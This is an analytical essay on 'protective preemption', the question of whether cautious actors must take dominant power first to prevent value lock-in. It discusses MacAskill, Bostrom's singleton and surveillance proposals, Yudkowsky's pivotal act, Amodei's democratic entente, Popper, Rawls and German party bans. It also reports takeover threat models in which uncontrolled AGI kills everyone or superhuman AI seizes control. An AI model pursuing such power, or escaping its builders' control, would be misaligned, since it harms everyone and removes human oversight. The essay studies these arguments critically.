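# Must cautious actors take power first to keep the future open?

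## What is the argument that cautious actors must take power first?

Several philosophers who write about the long-term future think that humanity should not settle yet on one set of values. Earlier generations were confident about things, such as slavery, that almost everyone now rejects, and the present generation is probably wrong about some things too. On this view, the largest choices should be left open for later people who will know more. But some people are not willing to wait. If they win power because others hold back, they can make those choices themselves. People who want to keep the future open therefore seem to need to take power first.

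In a hypothetical case, a dozen states form a coalition. Their citizens disagree about religion, animals and what kinds of minds it would be right to create, and the governments agree to leave such questions open for several generations. Then their intelligence services report on a rival state whose leaders are certain of their answers. Within two years, the rival will have AI systems that can run its army and police without the cooperation of the people who staff them now. After that, nobody inside or outside the country will be able to stop its leaders from settling those questions for the whole world. The coalition is ahead for now, and could use its lead to disarm the rival and put everyone else under supervision. It would then be doing much of what it feared from the rival, though its members would say they were doing it to keep the questions open.

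The coalition is a *cautious actor*, meaning a person, company, state or coalition that is unsure which values are right and wants to keep the choice open. Its rival is a *value-confident actor*, which is sure of its values and willing to impose them permanently. The coalition is considering *protective preemption*, which means taking dominant power, or imposing an order on everyone, first so that no value-confident actor can. The result would be a *protective order*, a set of enforced rules meant to stop anyone from closing off the future for everyone else.

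### What the coalition wants to protect

*Option value* is the worth of being able to choose later, with better knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two candidate value systems, each equally likely to be right, and that a future is worth 1 under the right one and 0 under the wrong one. Choosing today is worth 0.5 in expectation. If a century of thought would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9, and the option value is the difference, 0.4. Now add a probability *q* that somebody else will settle the choice permanently in the meantime, with a 0.5 chance of choosing correctly. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, and the option value falls to 0.4(1 − *q*). Somebody who cares about openness therefore can't simply ignore what others are doing, because waiting is worth less the more likely they are to settle the choice first.

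*Lock-in* is a state in which some values, rulers or institutions persist for an extremely long time and are very hard to change. The main source for this way of thinking is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). It uses "value lock-in" for the event that brings this state about, according to the definition quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which will at some point set. *Entrenchment* is weaker and more ordinary: it means making a rule or a ruler hard to remove, for a short time or a long one, as most constitutions do with some rules.

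MacAskill would like humanity to use the soft period for a *long reflection*, a long, safe stretch of time in which people work out what is valuable before they do anything irreversible. He thinks many centuries would be worth spending on it. But making the world that safe would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about things like global governance, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to prepare people to make. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this among the criticisms of the idea.

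A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, who applied it in *Superintelligence* (2014) mainly to the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability. In the made-up case, the rival will have such an advantage in two years, and the coalition may have one now.

### Why restraint might lose

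The *selection argument* is the claim that actors who seek power displace those who hold back from it, so that the power-seekers' values shape the future. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) makes an early, related argument. He imagines a future population in which some minds spend part of their resources on things like art, humour and friendship, while others spend everything on surviving and copying themselves. If nobody intervenes, the second group crowds out the first without conquering it, even as civilization becomes more complex and productive. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution rewards. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

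MacAskill lists several ways one culture can gain on another: by conquering it, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or growing its population faster. None of these is evidence that the growing culture's values are better, as he says himself of fertility and economic growth. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) quotes the key passage from his book, where he writes that to avoid locking in bad moral views, "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible". Under that approach, he argues, cultural evolution would decide how the future goes, and the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competition would suppress all the others.

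That sentence has two conditions, and both must be met. A state with the largest army in the world will not suppress other creeds if it has no wish to. MacAskill fears strength combined with intolerance, so it remains open whether the remedy should reduce the strength or the intolerance.

Hanson complains that the book conflates two processes. In one, a single power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody rules, and long competition makes a few "fit" values the most common. This is a good complaint, and it matters a great deal for anyone thinking of acting first, because the second process is far harder to stop. Unlike a takeover, slow selection has no culprit to disarm and no approximate date, so a cautious power would have to supervise every competitor for as long as competition could resume.

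Whether restraint really does lose, by either process, is supposed here and not argued, in order to see what would follow if it did.

### The argument, step by step

No single text lays the whole argument out, but it needs something like these steps:

1. An open future is very valuable, because nobody yet knows well enough which values are right.
2. Actors who hold back from power lose to actors who do not.
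3. The loss is permanent, because the winner will be able to lock in its values.
4. Only dominance can prevent the loss. Unless a cautious actor gains a decisive strategic advantage first, a value-confident one will.
5. A cautious actor with that much power would use it well, to keep the future open for everyone.
6. Therefore cautious actors must take dominant power first.

The sixth step does not quite follow from the first five. It also needs a moral premise, roughly that one ought to do whatever is necessary to protect something this valuable. Few people accept that premise without limits. For example, a hospital may not kill a healthy visitor, even if that is the only way to get the organs that would save five patients.

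Openness is not a neutral value, though its value is the step in the argument that cautious actors accept most easily. In a book review titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein points out that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, and that future generations may regret them. Stein still thinks openness is the most prudent choice. Even so, the coalition in the example would be enforcing its own commitment to openness on people who don't share it.

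The claim that restraint loses is ambiguous, because restraint can mean holding back from gaining power or holding back from imposing values. The selection argument is about power. A country that is deeply unsure about ethics can still keep a strong army and a fast-growing economy, and the argument doesn't imply that it will lose. Doubt about values becomes a handicap only if it makes the doubters weak, or if winning requires using power in ways that they refuse.

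History offers little support for the idea that a group that takes power can make its values permanent. A Happier World, a video channel with a series about MacAskill's book, retells one of his main examples. In 221 BC the state of Qin, influenced by a school that favoured harsh punishment and military strength, conquered China and cracked down on every competing school of thought. The dynasty fell fifteen years later. The values that lasted for two thousand years were those of Confucianism, which had conquered nobody and became the official outlook of successive dynasties until 1912. MacAskill would reply that AGI (AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) changes the situation. Software can be copied exactly and backed up without limit, so rulers could hand their goals to agents that don't age or change their goals. Once a single value system was dominant, no competitor would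 be left to dislodge it.

Hanson does not believe that immortality has this much effect. Firms, cities and nations also outlive their members, yet their values change all the time, and software doesn't die either, but it gets altered and it rots. These are analogies, as Qin is, and neither side can point to an actual AI-run regime. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes the more modest claim that values, institutions and the distribution of power *might* be locked in this century. It also argues that different groups may end up dividing the future's resources. If so, a cautious actor that fails to take power first could still keep a share of the future and go on reflecting there. Its loss would be lasting but partial, which would weaken the case for desperate measures.

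The next claim, that only dominance works, matters more to the argument than its brevity suggests, because it rules out every alternative. It also creates a problem for anyone who accepts that restraint loses. Suppose the coalition takes control, keeps the peace for fifty years and then considers stepping down. If actors who hold back always lose to actors who don't, stepping down is as dangerous as restraint was at the start. The reasoning that justifies taking power therefore also justifies keeping it, unless something has changed in the meantime to make restraint safe. World government is also one of the three routes to lock-in that MacAskill himself lists, along with space settlement and powerful AI.

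The claim that cautious actors would use dominance well is a prediction about how people behave once they have no rivals. The doubts they have today, while they still have rivals, are weak evidence for it.

### Three conclusions and three responses

People who find the argument persuasive draw different conclusions from it. One is that cautious actors *may* take power. On this view, if the coalition disarms its rival and supervises the rest, it wrongs nobody, and outsiders have no good ground for resisting. A stronger conclusion is that cautious actors *must* take power, so the coalition would do wrong by not acting. The weakest is that they would be *excused*. The takeover would still be a wrong, and the people subjected to it could resist and later claim redress, but the emergency would reduce the coalition's blame. This gives the coalition no reason to take power, because an excuse is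 only a plea made afterwards. The numbered argument is meant to show that cautious actors must take power, but much of the sympathy for it is probably sympathy for the view that they would be excused.

The coalition's options span a similar range. It could *defend itself* by becoming strong enough that the rival cannot dominate it, and leave the rest of the world alone. It could try to *bind everyone by rules*, itself included, for instance with inspected limits on what any government may hand over to AI systems. Or it could *take control*. Rules and control are not always easy to tell apart, since a strong state can impose rules on others. A fair test is whether the rules also constrain the state that enforces them. If, under a treaty, the coalition inspects the rival's computers but nobody inspects the coalition's, the coalition has taken control.

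MacAskill answers the selection problem with what he calls the *lock-in paradox*. He writes that some institutions and ideas have to be locked in "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values". (This resembles Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, about whether a tolerant society must tolerate those who would destroy it.) His examples give little support for protective preemption, which means closing a little now so that others can't close everything later. He wants to lock in certain forms of free speech, because he thinks moral views improve through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion. He also wants fairly free migration, so that people can leave societies they dislike, and room for political experiments such as charter cities, self-governing towns that try out their own laws. His most forceful proposal is an international norm or law, modelled on antitrust regulation, to keep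 any single country from becoming too populous.

All of these bind the people who propose them. The antitrust comparison is especially relevant because a competition authority prevents monopoly without buying up the whole market itself. So the paradox supports binding everyone by rules, but it does not by itself support the conclusion that cautious actors should take control. A passage from the book that Schliesser (2023) quotes in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* points against that conclusion. In it, MacAskill says the best course is to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, and to do so transparently, so that everyone can see that nobody will get to lock in their values. This would remove "the pressure to get there first" and so prevent a race in which the contestants skimp on precautions or use military force. A coalition that has just seized control cannot assure others that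 nobody will lock in their values.

In the same passage, MacAskill concedes that if lock-in is going to happen either way, people should push for the values that guide it to be open-minded and exploratory. This is about as close as the extracts come to supporting protective preemption, but it still falls short, since people can push for better values in many ways without taking power.

Getting from rules to control requires a further claim about enforcement. Antitrust law works because a state enforces it, and no state has authority over the nations. Hanson reads MacAskill as wanting enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition, and regards that power as dangerous in itself. The philosopher Eric Schliesser is more hopeful about rules. Schliesser (2022), *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues that a plurality of values does not require permanent war, and that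 people who value cultural plasticity should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, a subject in which he finds MacAskill uninterested. He also complains that the "we" who would do all this presumes to legislate for humanity without having asked it, which applies to rules as much as to conquest. The coalition has an alternative to taking control if rules among equals can hold. If rules hold only when one party is strong enough to impose them on all the others, the argument again depends on the claim that only dominance works, and the lock-in paradox does not provide the evidence that claim needs.

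## Who has argued for acting first, and on what grounds?

Some writers defend the claim that only dominance works, though they fear different things. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries about technologies that would let a few people, or a few frightened states, wreck civilization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), expects the first badly built AGI to kill everyone. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), fears dictatorships that nobody could overthrow once AI did the work of their police and soldiers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he is also competing in the race he writes about.

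### Why weaker measures might fail

Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, and considers what a government could do if it learned this. It could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. It could confiscate glass, but fragments would remain for a long time. Heavy penalties would not deter everyone, because some people would destroy a city even if they knew the police would catch them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

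Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to ruin civilization could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers shifts it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, that shift covers between a tenth and a twentieth of the range, which matches his figures.

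Bostrom generalizes from this case to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

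Policing individuals does not change the incentives of states. If a new weapon lets whoever strikes first destroy the enemy's forces and escape retaliation, each government may attack for fear that the other will, although both would prefer that neither did. One side's caution may not help much, and Bostrom concludes that only effective global governance would reliably solve such problems. He adds that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could similarly force the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

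Bostrom's historical evidence is the Cold War, when decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament even though both sides accepted that the danger was real. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, none has used one in war since 1945, and Bostrom himself gives treaties part of the credit. Partial measures have worked better than his argument suggests they would, though perhaps with a good deal of luck.

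Yudkowsky's case depends on how fast a dangerous ability spreads. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay the danger until smaller ones caught up. Building a safe but weak system doesn't help either, because it can't stop anyone else. He concludes that the first group with a safe AGI must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single very large action that prevents others from building an AGI that destroys the world.

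His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would take. He chose it partly because he expects every real candidate for such an act to remain politically unmentionable.

A milder act would have to meet three demands. The AI that performs it must be too weak to be dangerous, the act must stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it must be something people cannot already do without the AI. Yudkowsky thinks that no act meets all three. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Stopping them therefore takes plans that those people could not have devised themselves, and an AI that can devise and carry out such plans is not weak. An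 AI that posted well-argued comments on social media would be safe enough, but some developer would keep building AGI anyway.

This argument is strong against looking for one small, clever act, but weaker against combining many small acts. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with several layers of protection, none of which would be enough alone, and inspections, chip controls and safer designs might add up in a similar way. Yudkowsky's premises suggest the reply that the layers must add up to a complete halt, since a single developer who slips through can kill everyone. Whether they could depends on how many developers could build a dangerous system and how easily inspectors could find them. His essay gives estimates for both but little evidence.

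Amodei is not sure the balance of power between states will hold. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. He is also not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the side that fell behind. A very capable AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response seemed appropriate. He concedes that these things may prove infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

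### How much power each one asks for

Bostrom describes more power than the others do, but recommends it least. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a unified world order, or singleton, that could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. A singleton need not resemble a government. It could be a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on everyone else, if the code coordinated society closely enough, or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and only guaranteed security.

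One benefit of a singleton that Bostrom lists is close to protective preemption. Without a singleton, a single state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else. If a singleton already existed by then, the benefits of the technology could be shared more fairly. But everyone would depend on that one singleton. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can outcompete it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. Nobody could do any of this to a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom also warns that creating one by force, against opponents with significant power of their own, could be costly and risky. He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but that is a forecast and not a recommendation.

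The 2019 paper is more specific about what the authorities would do. In its most extreme illustration, everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A body above the states could ban the worst weapons and inspect for them. In one version, this body keeps its own nuclear arsenal in case anyone breaks the ban. That version amounts to taking control, because the rules would not also constrain the body that enforces them.

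This machinery would only suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and prevent disasters large enough to devastate civilization. States could go on disagreeing about everything else. But if nobody ever finds a defence against some easily made weapon, the world will stay vulnerable and the policing will have to be permanent.

Bostrom doesn't require that the power be legitimate. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He also argues for building the capacity early, since the warning might come only hours or days before the disaster. He admits that a surveillance system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gains control of it, and suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before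 it runs. He comes close to stating the argument for acting first when he writes that a well-meant project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism, by forestalling a worse project that somebody would otherwise start in a crisis. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. He says that his hypothesis is one reason in favour of these powers, and that he has not weighed it against the reasons on the other side.

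A pivotal act would have to be sustained, because factories could replace the world's chips if they were burned only once. Somebody would have to keep stopping them for as long as an unsafe AGI remained possible to build. The builders of the AGI used for the act would also have to deal with their own government, which would be unlikely to leave such a machine in private hands after seeing what it could do. They would need either a state's backing or enough power to resist one, and in the second case they would be something like a world government. Everyone else would have to trust both them and their machine. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out the task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, because he believes the alternative is everyone's death.

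In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an *entente*, a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries, develop AI quickly and gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would use that advantage to achieve military superiority and to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. More and more countries would join, until the most hostile governments were isolated and better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped the result would last, as an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union broke up. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* in order to attack it.

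*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made this kind of plan urgent by arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Tegmark counts Aschenbrenner among the entente's advocates. He notes that these advocates agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over the Earth, but predict that its builders will keep control. The coalition in the example also needs this additional premise, because it can't use its lead to protect anyone's choices if it can't control the AI that provides the lead.

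The 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to the earlier one, keeps most of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. But the emphasis has changed: a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could now contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to weaken them from the inside. He pays much more attention to what the democracies might do to their own citizens. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to scale up quickly.

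| Proposal | Who acts | Trigger | Means | Promised end state | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, stabilization (2019) | Global institutions or one dominant superpower | A technology that makes devastation likely by default, with the capacity to respond already in place | Close surveillance of individuals and power to overrule states | Technology can advance without ruin | The people who run the surveillance, and the body or state above the others |
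| Yudkowsky, pivotal act (2022) | The first builders of a safe AGI | AGI exists, but few groups have it | One very large act by the AGI | Nobody else can build an AGI that destroys the world | The builders and the AGI itself |
| Amodei, entente (2024) | A coalition of democracies | The approach of powerful AI | Denial of chips, rapid development, military superiority, shared benefits | Rivals accept the bargain and stop competing | The coalition's governments and AI companies |
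| Amodei, predominance (2026) | The United States and its democratic allies | The next several years, while China lags in chips | Denial of chips, AI for defence and intelligence, limits at home | Democracies contain autocracies, and a taboo covers the worst uses of AI | The same governments and companies, under closer watch |

### Is winning for everyone's good, or for the winner's?

Amodei makes two arguments for winning in his essays, and they justify different amounts of power. The self-interested argument is that the democracies must not lose. He writes that selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party would help it build a totalitarian state and possibly conquer its rivals. This argument justifies strong defences, and perhaps also a lead, if a small lead really can grow too large for rivals to close. It doesn't justify interfering in how a rival governs its own people once that rival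 is no longer a threat. Any side can make the same argument, so a Chinese official could use it against the United States.

The moral argument is that a democratic victory would be better for everyone, including people in the countries that lose. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what it does. He thinks it is important to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even in a world where several powers balance one another and none can conquer the rest. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist. Self-defence can't support that conclusion, which needs a claim about what is good for other people and a further claim that outsiders may act on it.

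Advocates of the moral argument must therefore also show that the winner would share the benefits and restrain itself. Amodei partly concedes the difficulty by ranking democracies that are strong in AI second among the actors he worries about most, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic governments. AI companies come fourth. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and subject autonomous weapons to oversight, perhaps from outside the executive. These rules mostly protect the coalition's own citizens. Foreigners would have to rely on the international taboo that he hopes will follow, and therefore largely on the coalition's restraint.

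The people who make the moral argument may also not be the people who use the power. Bostrom recalls that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build them first. They kept working after Germany's defeat, and the United States used the bombs on Japanese cities. Most of them favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence over the decision.

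When the danger is that everyone will die, the two arguments largely coincide. A rival government that shared Yudkowsky's beliefs and trusted the builders would have its own reasons to welcome a pivotal act, but one that did not share those beliefs would see the act as an attack on its industry. Tegmark rejects the entente under either argument because he expects both sides to lose control of the AGI they are racing to build.

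### How uncertain are they about values?

The argument for protective preemption is about cautious actors, but Amodei has little doubt about forms of government. He suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution, and that democracy may be the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future. On politics, this puts him close to a value-confident actor. His defenders could say that democracy itself keeps questions open, since voters can change their minds about religion, animals or new kinds of minds. That is a fair reply, but a coalition that was really unsure about values would also want room for political systems that nobody has tried yet. The lasting democratic dominance that Amodei calls an "eternal 1991" does not obviously provide it.

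The opponents in Yudkowsky's argument are careless rather than intolerant. His usual example is Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders, he says, openly disdain all talk of AGI safety. His argument resembles the selection argument in that careful builders lose to careless ones. But it does not depend on doubt about values, so a fanatic who wanted to survive would have as much reason to accept it as a sceptic would.

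Bostrom is the closest of them to a cautious actor. He warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might be over, because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. This concern for option value is an objection to the powers he describes, and he doesn't ask any particular state to take them. Amodei does name the states that should lead, but a government with no doubts about liberal democracy could adopt his plan unchanged. A government that did have doubts would first have to explain why it is entitled to rule out autocracy for everyone else.

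## What does the paradox of tolerance allow?

Liberals have long asked what entitles people who value tolerance to suppress anyone in their own societies. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known answer in a footnote to the seventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance, because a society that will not defend itself against the intolerant will fall to them. MacAskill's lock-in paradox has the same structure, with openness in place of tolerance. If Popper's reasoning justifies force against the enemies of tolerance, it might also justify force against an actor that is about to close off the future.

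### Popper's conditions

Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as people could counter them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he wanted society to claim the *right* to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue. Their leaders might forbid them to listen to argument, dismissing it as deceptive, and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols". His case for force therefore requires that opponents have given up argument for violence and that milder remedies no longer work. A party that preaches a repellent doctrine but is willing to debate anyone does not meet these conditions.

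Readers disagree about how far the note goes. *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, says that the far left and the far right have both grossly abused it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, denies that Popper was advocating censorship. The note's remarks about argument and public opinion support Mounk, but its last lines are harder to reconcile with his reading. In them, Popper writes that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder. The two passages are consistent if "incitement" means urging people to persecute somebody, which is more than holding an opinion, but Popper does not spell that out.

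The rest of the note matters more for protective preemption. *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* transcribes its opening lines, where Popper also describes a paradox of freedom, in which the bully is free to enslave the meek if nobody restrains anyone. He adds a paradox of democracy, in which the majority votes for a tyrant. To avoid all these paradoxes, he demands a government that protects its citizens equally, tolerates everyone willing to return the tolerance, and answers to the public. The right to suppress the intolerant therefore belongs to a government the public can control.

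This fits the chapter, in which Popper argues that political thinkers since Plato have asked who should rule, when they should have asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Anyone who says the cautious should take power is answering the question Popper rejected.

Later in the book he allows political violence in two cases. People may use it against a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, if their only aim is to make such reform possible. They may also use it to resist an attack on a democratic constitution. That might cover an uprising against the rival in the hypothetical case, if its regime is a tyranny, but it wouldn't cover a coalition that also put everyone else under supervision.

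### Rawls on intolerant sects

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) separates two questions that Popper treated as one. The first is whether an intolerant sect may complain if others refuse to tolerate it. Rawls thinks not, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves, and the sect rejects equal liberty. The second is whether tolerant people may therefore suppress the sect. Rawls thinks they usually may not, because the sect's members are still citizens under a just constitution, and their loss of standing to complain doesn't give anyone else a right to silence them.

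The tolerant may restrict the sect's freedom only when they believe, sincerely and with reason, that their own security and that of the institutions of liberty are in danger. "With reason" is a demanding condition, because in the preceding section Rawls requires a government that limits liberty of conscience to rely on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. A private theory about where a creed will lead in fifty years would not be enough. In later work he set an even stricter condition for restricting political speech, allowing it only in a constitutional crisis.

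Rawls was relaxed about intolerant sects because he thought people tend to become loyal to a just constitution that protects their liberties. A sect that arose in a free society would therefore probably lose its intolerance over time. But he recognized that a sect might be strong enough to impose its will from the start, or might grow too quickly for that loyalty to form. He called this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

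The coalition in the example faces almost exactly this dilemma. It and its rival share no constitution that could win the rival over, and the rival will be unstoppable within two years. Supporters of protective preemption can fairly say that Rawls's optimism does not extend to their case, but he doesn't give them permission to strike first either.

### Democracies that defend themselves

Lawyers had argued about the same problem before Popper wrote. In 1932, as the Nazis closed in on power in Germany, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen published a short essay in defence of democracy. He held that a democracy that tries to preserve itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. In his view, its supporters must stay loyal to democracy even as it falls, with only the hope that the ideal of freedom will one day return.

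Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had fled to the United States, took the opposite view in 1937. He argued for *militant democracy*, meaning a democracy that restricts the rights of people who would use those rights to abolish it. He thought fascism was more a technique for gaining power than a body of ideas, so there was little point in refuting it. He surveyed the laws that European democracies had passed against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, and wanted more of them. He accepted that democracies might have to violate their own fundamental principles for a time, and was willing to defend a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy.

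Loewenstein comes closer to protective preemption than anyone else in this tradition. He assumed that restraint loses, and he accepted that the defenders would do some of what they feared from their enemies. Kelsen stated the objection in its purest form, but his essay supports Loewenstein's side more than it seems to. Kelsen was writing about majorities, and the Nazis never won a majority in a free election; their best result was 37 per cent, in July 1932. His principle does not forbid a democracy to stop a minority that has a third of the vote and a private army. He also took comfort in the hope that freedom would return, as it did in West Germany after foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime. If a value-confident actor could make its rule permanent and no outsiders were left to end it, that hope would be baseless, and Kelsen would lose much of his reason for accepting democracy's defeat.

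The political theorist Alexander Kirshner looked for a position between them in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He starts from the claim that everyone, including opponents of democracy, has a legitimate interest in taking part in politics. Defenders of democracy may therefore intervene only when antidemocrats stop others from taking part, and only as far as they must to restore that ability. They may not use the emergency to purge politics of bad opinions or to build their ideal democracy. Every intervention also makes the regime less democratic, and the defenders must take responsibility for that loss. Kirshner calls this self-limiting militant democracy.

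In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018), Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object that militant democracy lets an elite decide which citizens count as democrats, and so exposes some people to domination in order to protect everyone from it. They prefer a social model, in which institutions spread political and economic power widely enough that few citizens are drawn to an authoritarian party. The objection is serious, and anyone who wants to keep the future open should probably want such institutions anyway. But these institutions take a long time to work, and the coalition has two years.

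### Germany's party bans

West Germany wrote militant democracy into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Under article 21, a party is unconstitutional if it seeks, through its aims or its supporters' behaviour, to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government can apply for a ban, which only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose.

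The court has banned two parties. In 1952 it dissolved the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi group that had won 11 per cent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it dissolved the Communist Party, which had won only 2.2 per cent in the latest federal election. The judges held that they could ban a party even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

Sixty years later the court abandoned that rule in a case about the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. A first attempt to ban the party began in 2001 and failed in 2003, chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in it (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). Their presence made it hard for a court to tell how much of the evidence came from the state itself. Three of the seven judges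 thought this defect could not be repaired, which was enough to end the case. The Bundesrat applied again in 2013, after the services had deactivated their informants.

In January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to ban the National Democratic Party. The court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), gives its reasons. The judges found that the party's aims violated human dignity, that its character resembled National Socialism, and that it worked towards its aims systematically. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, the other parties refused to form coalitions with it, and it had failed to establish itself permanently in any state parliament in more than fifty years. To ban a party, the court now requires "specific and weighty indications" that the party's efforts could possibly succeed. *Germany’s New Militant Democracy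 Regime* (Molier and Rijpkema, 2018) presents this criterion, which the court calls potentiality, as part of a new approach to party bans.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the judges call a party ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". They insist that it does not prohibit an ideology, because the party must actively fight the constitutional order, though it need not pose a specific danger. They treat the use of force as weighty evidence that a party might succeed, and leave lesser intimidation to the police and the criminal courts. Once a party meets the test for a ban, the judges do not ask separately whether a ban would be proportionate.

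Parliament added a milder sanction later in 2017. The court used it in 2024 to exclude the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding for six years.

### The AfD and the problem of timing

Alternative for Germany (AfD), the subject of the present dispute, is in the reverse of the NPD's situation. The AfD can plainly win power. It took about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election, and Henrich reports support above 40 per cent in some states in *Warum so viele Juristen ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren fordern*. It is harder to establish what the party as a whole is trying to do.

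Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025. In February 2026, an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using that label until a final ruling (Shelton and Hallam, 2026, *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*). The judges were sufficiently certain that people inside the party were working against the constitutional order. But in the passage quoted in News.at's *Gutachten*, they did not find that these efforts gave the whole party an anti-constitutional character.

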